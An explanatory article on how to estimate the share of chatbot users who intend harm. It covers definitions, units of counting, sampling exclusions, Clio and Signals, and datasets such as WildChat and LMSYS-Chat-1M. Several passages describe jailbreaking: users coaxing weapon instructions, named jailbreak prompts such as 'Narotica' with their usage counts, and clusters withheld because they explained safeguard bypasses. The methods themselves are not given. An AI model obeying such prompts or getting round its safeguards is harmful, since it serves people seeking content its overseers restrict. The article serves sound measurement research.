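# Do most chatbot users intend harm? How the share of malicious use is estimated, and what the figures can show

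## The question and the choice of what to count

A chatbot is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. People use chatbots for help with letters, homework, recipes and software. Some also use them to write scam messages or malware, or to torment a former partner. The companies that run chatbots and hold the records of their use, known as providers, ban accounts for such misuse and publish some figures about it. To tell whether these users are a small minority or a majority, one has to estimate their share, which depends on what one counts and what one divides by.

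The claim that most chatbot users intend harm is true only if more than half of the people who use chatbots over a stated period intend to hurt someone. It also depends on who counts as malicious. That could be anyone who makes one spiteful request in a year, or only people who mainly want to use the chatbot for harm. The first definition is far easier to meet, so anyone who defends or attacks the claim should say which one they mean.

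Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, put ChatGPT at 700 million weekly users in July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults. A year later, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the company had passed one billion. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from the end of September, gives a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users, which may include users of products other than ChatGPT. If most of those users were malicious, more than 600 million people would be using one company's products with harmful intent in a single week. Google reports monthly users instead. Its *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) appeared in August, and its parent company, Alphabet, repeated the total with its October results. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts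 the total a year earlier at 650 million. Someone who uses a chatbot once a month would be counted in Google's total but missing from most of OpenAI's weekly totals, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable. They also can't be added to get two billion people, because some people use both products.

Evidence about what chatbot users do comes from five sources. Provider logs are stored conversations, which a provider can sort with a classifier (a program, often itself a language model, that puts messages or conversations into categories). Public conversations are chats that users agreed to let outsiders read, as in WildChat, a dataset that Chatterji and colleagues used to check their classifiers against human judgment. Enforcement counts are the numbers of bans, appeals and reports to authorities that providers publish in periodic transparency reports. Threat reports describe particular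 malicious operations that a provider investigated and stopped; Anthropic's *Usage policy update* mentions the company's first, from March 2025. Surveys record what people say they do with chatbots, so they detect misuse only if respondents admit it.

For some time there was almost no data on how often people misused chatbots. While the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute how many people used chatbots for prohibited purposes and how often those people got past the filters. Their answer was "We don't know." They also argued that providers could easily find out, since estimating a frequency takes only a small sample. They were right about the sampling, because a random sample of 100,000 conversations would be enough to estimate a share of 0.1% to within about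 0.02 percentage points. But that margin holds only if somebody has first decided what the label means and then labelled every conversation in the sample correctly.

### Malice, harm, rule-breaking and disturbing text

Four properties get mixed up in discussions of misuse.

- *Malicious intent* is a user's purpose of causing harm to someone, whatever the text of the request looks like. A person who means to hurt only themselves is in danger, and does not count as malicious.
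- *Harmful use* is use that causes or helps to cause harm, whether or not the user meant it.
- A *policy violation* is use that breaks the provider's rules.
- *Disturbing content* is text that would alarm or upset a reader, such as a description of a killing.

Harm without malice is common enough that it takes up two of the three categories in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The malicious category is use to harm others, for instance by making fake sexual images of a real person. Another is over-reliance, as when someone asks a chatbot about the divorce laws in their state and doesn't know that the answer is unreliable. The last is objectionable output that nobody requested. For example, Lensa, an app that makes avatars, generated nude images of women who had only uploaded selfies. A count of harmful use would include all three categories, but a count of malicious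 users should include only people who set out to harm somebody.

Policy violations are no better as a measure of malice. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in the version in force in November 2025, listed academic dishonesty directly above fraud, scams, spam and impersonation, and political campaigning directly below them. An older policy from Anthropic placed plagiarism and pyramid schemes alongside disinformation campaigns. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes changes that took effect on 20 November 2026, including clearer restrictions on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them and clearer requirements for high-stakes uses. A start-up that trains a rival model on ChatGPT's answers breaks those rules, but few people would equate it with a blackmailer. When a provider tightens a rule, the violation rate can rise even if every user behaves exactly as before.

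Six imaginary users show how far the four properties come apart.

| User | Malicious intent | Harmful use | Policy violation | Disturbing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime novelist drafting a poisoning | No | Normally no | Normally no | Yes |
| Security tester probing a client's server | No | No | No, if the owner consents | Looks alarming |
| Curious person trying to get round the rules | No | Rarely | Usually yes | Often |
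| Student who hands in a chatbot's essay | Mostly no | Arguable | Yes, under OpenAI's 2025 rules | No |
| User at risk of self-harm | No | Possible, if the answers make things worse | Depends on the request | Yes |
| Fraudster who wants a polite email | Yes | Yes, once the email deceives someone | Yes | No |

The fraudster is the only clear case of malice in the table, and the fraudster's request is bland. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by the kind of output the user wanted, and one of their model examples of an ordinary task was "Rewrite this email to make it more formal". A bank clerk or a man about to empty a pensioner's account might type those words. Only what the sender does with the email afterwards would reveal the purpose. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their categories often concern the user's intention, so they never directly observe the right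 answer and have to rely on the guess a sensible human reader would make.

The novelist is the reverse case. She may ask which poisons act slowly, how a body looks after two days and whether a pathologist would notice. A classifier that looks for talk of murder will probably flag the conversation as a possible breach of the rules. The flag is reasonable given her words, but it doesn't show her purpose, so a count of such flags includes conversations about crime fiction along with any malicious ones.

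Even a careful human reader may be unable to tell whether the security tester means harm. He asks for code that exploits a weakness in a server, and an attacker would ask for the same code. Such a request is *dual-use*, meaning that the answer serves harmless and harmful purposes equally well. Anthropic's rule depends on permission. It forbids malicious attacks on computers and networks but supports the search for vulnerabilities "with the system owner's consent". That is a sensible distinction, but the consent is usually in a contract outside the chat log, which contains at most the user's word for it.

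People who try to get around a chatbot's rules, a practice known as jailbreaking, often just want to see whether they can. Someone might coax a model into giving instructions for a weapon, take a screenshot, show it to friends and close the window. The request probably broke the rules, and the provider has good reason to care, because the same trick would work for a would-be attacker. But the episode is weak evidence of how many users intend harm unless there is some sign of why the person wanted the instructions.

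Students who use chatbots to cheat matter to the count because there may be so many of them. Chatterji and colleagues classed 10.2% of all ChatGPT messages as requests for tutoring or teaching. Nobody knows how many of those came from students breaking their school's rules, and some cheating will fall under other categories, such as writing. If, for illustration, one in ten of the tutoring messages involved cheating, those messages alone would make up about 1% of all traffic. An analyst who treated every policy violation as malicious would then report a large malicious population made up mainly of teenagers cheating on schoolwork. Cheating is arguably wrong, since it deceives a teacher and may lower an honest classmate's ranking. But the student's purpose is to get a grade, and counting that as intent to harm would change the meaning of the claim in order to defend it.

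A user at risk of self-harm writes things that would frighten any reader and wishes nobody else ill. This case needs particular care, because the most detailed prevalence figures that OpenAI has published on sensitive conversations are about exactly such users. (*Prevalence* is the share of a stated population that has some property in a stated period; the *denominator* is the total one divides by to get it.)

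### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how often conversations showed signs of three kinds of trouble. For each kind, it gave a share of weekly users and a share of messages.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users' share divided by messages' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
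| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |
| Suicide (two different definitions) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |

All of these figures measure distress, not malice, and counting them as misuse is the first error that the table of six users is meant to prevent. They are useful here for showing how much the unit of counting matters.

OpenAI's two suicide figures differ in definition as well as unit. The 0.15% covers users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The 0.05% covers messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, which is a wider definition, since a person can have thoughts of suicide (ideation) without any plan. Applying the wider definition to users would presumably have given more than 0.15%, and applying the narrower one to messages less than 0.05%, so the ratio of three between the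 figures understates the effect of changing the unit alone. For psychosis or mania and for emotional attachment, OpenAI gives one description for both units, and the ratios are seven and five. These ratios are rough. Because 0.01% is heavily rounded, the true ratio for psychosis or mania could be anywhere from about four to fifteen.

The gap has a simple cause. A user enters the count as soon as one conversation in the week shows the sign, while all of that user's other messages, about pasta or spreadsheets, go into the denominator of the message share. Chatterji and colleagues report 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, which is about 26 messages each. If a user with signs of psychosis or mania also sends about 26 messages a week, a ratio of seven means that roughly four of them show the signs. (That mixes a July figure with an October one, and people in distress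 may well write more than average, so it is only a sketch.) In general:

share of messages = share of users × fraction of those users' messages that show the sign × how much those users write, relative to the average user

The last factor can make the share of messages larger than the share of users. If 999 of 1,000 users each send 26 harmless messages a week and the other sends 1,300, all for a scam, then 0.1% of users are malicious but 4.8% of messages are, a share nearly fifty times higher. The share of users seems to be the larger figure for distress, though the share of messages could easily be larger for organised fraud. We can't tell from OpenAI's mental-health estimates which pattern malicious use follows.

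Researchers face the same choice when they draw a sample. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from a group of about 130,000 users. One contained 1.58 million messages and represented each person in proportion to how much they wrote, while the other included at most six messages from each person. A scam operator who sends 1,300 messages a week would be heavily represented in the first sample, but in the second he would count about as much as someone who asks for recipes.

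The conversation is a unit between the message and the user, and it is often the smallest unit from which purpose can be judged. One synthetic example in *How People Use ChatGPT* is the message "10 more", which makes sense only because the user had earlier asked for cultural activities to do with teenagers. If the user had asked for subject lines to trick people into opening a virus, the same message would be part of an attack. The researchers therefore gave their classifier up to ten earlier messages along with each one it sorted. Even a whole conversation may be too small a unit. In a later post about recognising danger, OpenAI said that signals can be spread across messages or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations, and that some risks only become clear over time. A count of alarming single messages will miss a user whose messages each look harmless but together show intent to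 harm.

The claim that most users intend harm is about people, so the share of users bears on it most directly. The share of messages is also useful, but it measures how much of the traffic serves harmful ends. Converting one to the other requires the two extra factors in the formula above, and outsiders rarely know either.

OpenAI itself cautions that some users show signs of more than one kind of trouble, so adding 0.07%, 0.15% and 0.15% would count those people two or three times. The company also warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. Because these events are so rare, a small change in definition can change the estimate as much as a real change in behaviour would.

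### Weeks and years

The share of users who misuse a chatbot also depends on the period counted. If 0.1% of users do so in any given week, we can't work out from that figure alone what share do so in a year.

The same weekly share of misusers can produce very different yearly shares. In a fixed population where everyone uses the chatbot every week and 0.1% misuse it, the yearly share is also 0.1% if the misusers are always the same people. If instead each user has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it each week, the probability of going all 52 weeks without misuse is 0.999^52, or about 94.9%. About 5.1% of users then misuse the chatbot at least once in the year, roughly fifty times the share in the first case.

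Real behaviour is presumably somewhere in between, since a person who ran a scam last week is likelier than a stranger to run one this week. What decides the matter is how many weeks of the year the average misuser is active:

yearly share = 52 × weekly share ÷ average number of active weeks per misuser

If the weekly share is 0.1% and misusers are active in ten weeks of the year on average, they make up 0.52% of users over the year. If each misuser is active in only one week, the yearly share is 5.2%, the maximum. The independent draw gives a slightly lower figure because a few people are drawn twice by chance. A provider can calculate the average number of active weeks from its logs, at least for accounts, but an outsider who has only a weekly percentage can't and should give the range.

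A low weekly figure is less reassuring than it looks if the question is how many people have *ever* tried to do harm. If 1.4% of users misused the chatbot each week, and each week's misusers were drawn independently, about 52% of users would have misused it at least once by the end of the year. Message shares can mislead even more. At 26 messages a week, a typical user sends about 1,350 a year. If every user sent exactly one malicious message a year, malicious messages would be 0.07% of the traffic, which is of the same order as the shares in OpenAI's table, yet every user would count as malicious on the loosest reading of the claim. Nobody has evidence that people behave this way, but a tiny share of messages can't by itself rule it out.

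On the other hand, someone who wants an alarming number can get one by lengthening the period and counting every user who lapses even once. A majority who each sent one bad message among 1,350 would be very different from a majority who use chatbots as a tool for harm, but most people who hear that most users intend harm will picture the second group.

In practice, some people try a chatbot for a month and stop, so more people use it over a year than in any one week. This lowers the yearly share of malicious users. If 1.2 million persistent misusers are among 1.2 billion weekly users, they make up 0.1% of that week's users, but if 2 billion different people use the chatbot over the year, the same 1.2 million make up 0.06% of the year's users. Growth in the number of users also lowers the share over time. If a provider stopped the same number of malicious users in September 2026 as in July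 2025, their share of weekly users would fall by about two fifths, only because weekly users had grown from 700 million to 1.2 billion.

### Accounts and people

Every figure for ChatGPT "users" so far counts email addresses and browser cookies rather than people. Chatterji and colleagues explain in a footnote that they count logged-in users by email address, so a person with a work address and a private one can appear twice. They count logged-out users by cookie, a small file a website leaves on a device to recognise it later. A logged-out user who clears their cookies and returns in the same week is counted again, as is one who switches from a phone to a laptop. The researchers expect the number of accounts to exceed the number of people "somewhat".

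A modest excess of accounts over people does little damage when it comes from ordinary users. But people who intend harm have more reason than others to hold many accounts, to spread their activity thinly or to carry on after a ban. If 999 people have one account each and one fraudster has 20, the fraudster is 0.1% of the people but holds nearly 2% of the accounts (20 of 1,019). If the provider closes all 20, its published total of banned accounts rises by 20 because of one person, which is one of several reasons to treat such counts with care. Replacement accounts also distort yearly figures, because one persistent offender who opens a new account each month appears in the records as twelve people who each misused the service briefly.

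News reports tend to skip this step. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) multiplied OpenAI's 0.15% by the 800 million weekly users the company then reported to get about 1.2 million people. The multiplication is correct, and the result is worth knowing because a rare problem in a huge population still affects many people. But the headline treated accounts as people, and "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" as intent. A similar headline about malice would be just as easy to write. At 1.2 billion weekly users, a share of 0.1% is 1.2 million, which sounds large even though it excludes 99.9% of users.

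One account can also represent several people, such as a family or a gang sharing a login. The largest gap between accounts and people comes from businesses that build a provider's model into their own products through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. One business account may then serve thousands of customers who never signed up with the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* counts as users the individuals on its own apps, developers, cloud customers and the end users of other companies' products. Chatterji and colleagues studied only ChatGPT's consumer plans, leaving out the business, enterprise and education ones. A percentage from one of these populations doesn't apply to the other, and a fraud ring with some technical skill might well prefer the API.

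Any single provider also serves only some chatbot users. Rijo cites figures from the measurement company Comscore, which did not disclose the size of its panels, for the share of American prompts going to each of seven assistants. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50% and Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, so a study of ChatGPT would have covered much less of the tracked traffic in June than in January. Applying the results from either month to chatbot users in general requires assuming that people with malicious intent choose among chatbots in the same way as other users.

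## Providers' studies of their own records, and what they leave out

A provider can see more of what its users do than anyone else can. OpenAI's records for *How People Use ChatGPT* included messages and each account's country, subscription plan, date of first use and, if the user had supplied it, age. Someone at the company could in principle follow a suspicious account from week to week and read everything it sent. Outsiders can't, so providers' own studies are the natural place to look for an estimate of the share of users who are malicious.

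But providers can't use these records freely, and they have reasons to keep the results to themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described a tool that Anthropic built for studying conversations in bulk, and explained why so little of this research existed. Users confide private and business matters to chatbots. Reading conversations by hand is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Usage figures can also reveal to competitors who a company's customers are. The researchers published a ranking of the most common uses of Claude although they thought it might harm Anthropic commercially. Providers would presumably be even more reluctant to publish a figure for malicious use, since it could also bring bad publicity from rivals and journalists.

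Anthropic's privacy policy permits analysis of conversations in aggregated, anonymised form. Only a few employees may read individual conversations, for purposes such as enforcing the rules. A researcher who finds an odd result therefore usually can't read the conversations behind it to see what the users were trying to do.

Time limits on storage also make it hard to estimate a yearly share of malicious users, which takes records covering the whole year. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how conversations with Claude had changed over a year, but the ordinary records didn't go back far enough. The researchers instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. People who click those buttons aren't typical, and the researchers warned that such data may over-represent conversations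 that went wrong.

Providers' studies often leave out business customers entirely. The published Clio results exclude Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers. Some organisations also have "zero retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations, and Anthropic excludes those accounts even when it uses Clio to look for abuse. It has since announced that it will keep all traffic on its most capable class of models, Mythos, for 30 days for safety purposes. This narrows the gap for future investigators, but not for anyone studying 2024 or 2025.

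Researchers can also exclude users because of a setting that has nothing to do with misuse. According to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, six leading American companies use customers' chats to train their models, and only some let customers opt out. OpenAI lets them opt out, and its researchers exclude everyone who has done so from their studies.

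### How OpenAI sampled and sorted ChatGPT messages

Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from ChatGPT's consumer plans, from May 2024 to the summer of 2025, and picked one message at random from each. An internal program named Privacy Filter removed names and other personal details. Language models then classified each message by whether it related to paid work, its topic, the kind of output the user wanted, the occupational activity it resembled and whether the user seemed satisfied. The models received at most 5,000 characters of any message. Nobody on the research team read any of the text.

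By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance (29%), seeking information (24%) and writing (24%) together made up about 77% of conversations. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role play for 0.4%.

Taking one message per conversation gives every conversation the same weight, so a 100-message scam counts no more than a single question about pasta. OpenAI later switched to sampling messages directly, which changed some of the shares, according to its *Download data and methodology*, published with the first release of its regular data series, Signals.

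Neither way of sampling yields a figure for malice, because none of the labels identifies harmful requests. The topic classifier puts each message into one of 24 categories, such as "Translation", "Cooking and Recipes" and "Computer Programming". A phishing email would probably go under "Personal Writing or Communication" and a piece of malware under "Computer Programming". A stalker's question about where somebody works would count as a request for specific information. The "Other" and "Unclear" categories collect whatever doesn't fit elsewhere, so they shouldn't be read as a count of misuse.

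The paper also has a section on "User Intent", which sorts messages into Asking (49%), where the user wants information or advice; Doing (40%), where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something; and Expressing (11%), where the user wants neither. These categories don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so requests for a ransom note and a thank-you letter would both count as Doing.

The 4.2% for programming would be the same whether all of those messages asked for malware or none did. A chart divided into uses such as homework, recipes and emails would have no slice for crime however much crime there was, so the missing slice doesn't show that crime is rare. Very small groups can also disappear. In the breakdown by occupational activity, the researchers merged activities with fewer than 100 users into a category labelled "Suppressed".

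### The people missing from the ChatGPT sample

Chatterji and colleagues removed five groups before classifying anything, so even a perfect classifier for malice would have missed some of the people who matter most.

| Left out | Why it matters for a count of malicious users |
|---|---|
| Banned or deactivated accounts | Includes people whom OpenAI caught breaking its rules |
| Deleted conversations | A criminal has a reason to delete the evidence, though so does someone with an embarrassing medical question |
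| Users who opted out of training | Cautious people of all kinds, some of whom may have something to hide |
| Users who gave an age under 18 | Takes out a lot of homework, and also any bullying of classmates |
| Logged-out users | They have no account to lose, which may suit someone who expects a ban |

These exclusions make sense in a study of the economic uses of ChatGPT. Most of them protect privacy, and dropping banned accounts would hardly change the share of messages about cooking. In a study of misuse, however, dropping banned accounts would lower the estimated share of malicious users, because banned users are surely more likely than average to have meant harm. This holds even though providers catch only some malicious users and ban some people whose offence harmed nobody.

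Bans also take time, which could distort a trend. If a provider excludes every account banned by the day it draws the sample, a scammer who was active in June 2024 and banned that August will be missing from the June 2024 data. A scammer active in the last week of the sample may still be included because the provider hasn't caught them yet. Misuse would then seem to rise towards the end of the period even if it had stayed level. Chatterji and colleagues measured no such trend, but anyone who adds a harm classifier to data of this kind should expect an apparent rise.

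### How Clio groups conversations

Chatterji and colleagues chose their categories in advance. Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to find activities that nobody had thought to look for. It works in five steps.

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary of one aspect of it, such as the task the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts them into groups known as clusters.
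3. Clio discards every cluster that has too few different accounts or too few conversations.
4. Claude looks at a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Claude audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy.

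The privacy protection appears to work. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small organisation. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and they found no such information in the final cluster descriptions. The process costs an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. In a sample of a million conversations from October 2024, the largest category was web and mobile app development, which made up just over 10%.

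The same protection hides rare behaviour. Clio drops a cluster that represents only three people, harmful or not, because it might identify them. The programmer Simon Willison, in notes on a video from Anthropic, reports that the aim was for every cluster to represent at least 1,000 users. If this means 1,000 users in the sample, each with one conversation, an activity would need to make up at least 0.1% of a sample of a million conversations to get its own cluster. Ten kinds of misuse at 0.05% each would add up to 0.5% of all conversations, and all ten could be missing from the published list.

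Some of that misuse would end up inside larger clusters instead. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a request for a fake invoice may be grouped with thousands of requests for real ones, under a title that describes the real ones.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. They found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Staff also found several accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed before the 2024 American elections was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which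 its rules forbade.

These cases show that a provider can find misuse that the public version of Clio would hide. Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers for mistakes. But the cases include both deliberate abuse and rule-breaking with no obvious victim, and they come without totals, so nobody can calculate the share of malicious users from them. Investigators also found them by looking for misuse, which makes them poor evidence of how common it is.

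Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio "cannot definitively determine user intentions behind a request", because users may misstate their purpose or spread a harmful project across several models. They added that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious cases, such as a single instance of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. A Clio chart therefore can't show that Claude has no malicious users.

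### The studies of 2026

Providers have published much more since then, most of it about work and the economy. OpenAI (2026) launched Signals in February to inform decisions about training, education and jobs. The latest edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), was published on 26 October and covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans up to September 2026. It still sorts messages by topic and into Asking, Doing and Expressing, and does not measure harm.

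The February release again left out banned accounts, along with most of the other groups missing from the 2025 paper. It also added differential privacy, a technique that puts a little random error into published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. An error that hardly affects a topic with a quarter of all messages could swamp a category with a few dozen, and many serious kinds of misuse would presumably be that small.

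Anthropic's regular Economic Index has a similar focus. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess the skills each conversation involved, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal. These purpose categories don't distinguish fraud from legitimate work. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) sampled conversations more often, so that readers could follow use by the hour, and added a classifier for what each conversation produced.

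In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reported on a trial that let outside researchers choose the questions. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each got results from roughly 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. The conversations were processed by Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. The Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude, the Oxford group how people feel while using it, and METR how much time it saves programmers. None set out to measure malice, though some clusters turned out to describe breaches of Anthropic's rules.

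Anthropic gave the groups most of those clusters but withheld the ones that explained how users had bypassed its safeguards. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company altered or removed clusters covering 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. Its reviewers were also looking for privacy problems and poor-quality results, and a cluster about jailbreaking can contain unrelated conversations, so these percentages are not rates of jailbreaking.

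The appendix also warns that Clio, which misses rare cases, can report problems where there are none. Claude names the clusters under instructions to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and it tends to find a problem when asked for one. As a result, it may label sound legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and isn't allowed to answer "nothing", it will report a problem in every one. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead, and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

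Small clusters will probably become even harder to see. Privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. Anthropic responded that it would raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially". The change is good for users' privacy, but future releases will show less of any misuse that involves only a few people.

*Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, comes closest to measuring harm and is the study most likely to be misread. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over decisions the user should make. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one example, Claude confirmed a user's belief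 that government agencies were stalking them. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

These figures concern risk to the user. The researchers removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent before rating the rest, because they held that a model shouldn't empower someone to pursue harmful goals. The 0.076% therefore can't be used to estimate malicious use or to show that it is rare. The number of conversations removed in the first step wouldn't help either, because that step also removed ordinary coding requests and other conversations unrelated to the subject.

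Some of the conversations that remained involved possible harm to other people. In one cluster, users had Claude script their romantic messages, including "psychological manipulation tactics". In another, users drew on Claude's verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, relatives and business opponents. Many of these people probably thought they were in the right. The screening program evidently didn't treat them as malicious, but a different program or reader might have.

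### How far the missing users could move an estimate

Even if a provider ran a reliable classifier for malice on a sample like OpenAI's, the result would describe only the users in the sample. The excluded users might be more or less likely to intend harm. Without any information about them, one can still calculate the lowest and highest values the true share could take.

Let *b* be the share of all users whom the study leaves out, *p* the measured prevalence of malicious intent among those who remain, and *q* the unknown prevalence among those left out. The true prevalence is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

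true prevalence = (1 − b)p + bq

The true prevalence lies between (1 − b)p, if none of the excluded users are malicious (*q* = 0), and (1 − b)p + b, if all of them are (*q* = 1). With b = 20% and p = 0.5%, the lower bound is 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4%, and the upper bound is 0.4% + 20% = 20.4%. These inputs are illustrative, since no provider has published either number for malicious intent.

| Share of users left out (b) | Lowest possible prevalence | Highest possible prevalence |
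|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.48% | 5.48% |
| 20% | 0.40% | 20.40% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 50.25% |

(All three rows assume a measured prevalence of 0.5%.)

The gap between the bounds equals *b*, the share of users left out, and a bigger sample doesn't shrink it. In a simple random sample of 1.1 million, chance would put a measured share of 0.5% off by only about 0.01 percentage points, while leaving out a fifth of the users adds 20 points of uncertainty. Even when a study covers millions of conversations, it's worth checking first which users were not eligible for the sample.

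Even in the worst case, a measured prevalence of 0.5% allows for a malicious majority only if the study leaves out more than about 49.7% of all users. Just above that share, practically everyone left out would have to be malicious. If the study leaves out a fifth of users, at least 79.6% of all users aren't malicious, whatever the excluded users are like. These bounds account for missing users but not for wrong labels, so they hold only if the classifier is right about the users in the sample. They also apply only to the population that *b* refers to, such as ChatGPT's consumer users.

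The upper bound is very pessimistic because it treats everyone who clears their chat history or opts out of model training as malicious. More information about the excluded groups would narrow the range. Suppose the missing 20% of users consists of 1% whose accounts were banned and 19% left out for other reasons. If every banned user was malicious and the other 19% were as likely to be malicious as users in the sample, the true prevalence would be about 1.5%. If the 19% were ten times as likely, it would be 2.35%. These assumptions are guesses about people nobody has measured, but each can be debated separately, which is an improvement on a range from 0.4% to 20.4%.

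*b* and *p* must be in the same unit, so a prevalence among messages has to be paired with the share of *messages* left out. For ChatGPT, outsiders can't estimate even the simpler figure with any confidence. Chatterji and colleagues describe logged-out users as "a minority share" of users over the period, which could mean 5% or 45%. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing the size of each excluded group and running its classifiers on whatever records it still has of the accounts it banned.

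## Conversations that outsiders can read

To look for malice without a provider's help, researchers need conversations they can read themselves. Some have offered people a free chatbot in return for their chats, and others have collected chats that users put online. On the social network X, outsiders could count the images that the chatbot Grok posted publicly. None of these methods reaches a typical group of users, so it matters whether the people who took part were more or less likely than others to mean harm.

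### Free chatbots in return for data

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released about a million conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. They had offered two free chatbots, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Visitors did not need an account, but they first had to agree that the researchers might publish their data, then confirm this in a pop-up window. The conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections).

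OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for unsafe text, flagged 6.05% of the users' messages. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12%. At least one of the two flagged 10.46%, a figure easily misrepresented as the share of misuse. Of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual. The others, flagged for reasons such as violence or harassment, make up about 0.7% of all user messages.

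Much of the sexual text in WildChat seems to have been erotic fiction, though sexual text can be malicious, for instance when it is about a real classmate. Zhao and colleagues searched for seven jailbreaking prompts that users had copied from the internet, several of them with names like "NsfwGPT" and "EroticaChan". The most common, "Narotica", instructs the chatbot to write an interactive erotic story. 211 users sent it 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each. All seven prompts together had at most 1,297 users, around 0.6% of the IP addresses.

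Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that their users were unusual, because Hugging Face attracts people who work in IT and links to the chatbots had circulated on Reddit. They also suspected that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. People could ask WildChat for erotica without risking the loss of an account, as they would on ChatGPT. But fraudsters had little reason to draft scams on a service that warned them twice about publication. WildChat therefore probably exaggerates the demand for erotica and may miss serious crime, so it isn't clear whether it overstates or understates malice.

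The other large collection from that period is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which contains a million conversations with 25 models. They took place between April and August 2023 on a free website where people could try out and compare models without registering. In the site's Chatbot Arena, visitors could talk to two anonymous models side by side. OpenAI's tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or about 5%, including conversations in which only the chatbot's answer was flagged. A newer version of the tool flagged 4.72% of users' prompts in Chatbot Arena data (*EvalTree*, 2025).

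People visit a site like this to see what models will do, and an obvious test is whether a model will write something it shouldn't. The flagged share also depended heavily on the model, even on the same website in the same year. OpenAI's tool flagged a user's message in 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3.2% of those with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Perhaps people who wanted explicit text had learned which model would write it, or perhaps a few of them sent thousands of prompts. Zheng and colleagues noticed groups of near-identical prompts that somebody had probably submitted by script. Outsiders can't determine the cause because the published data doesn't link conversations to users.

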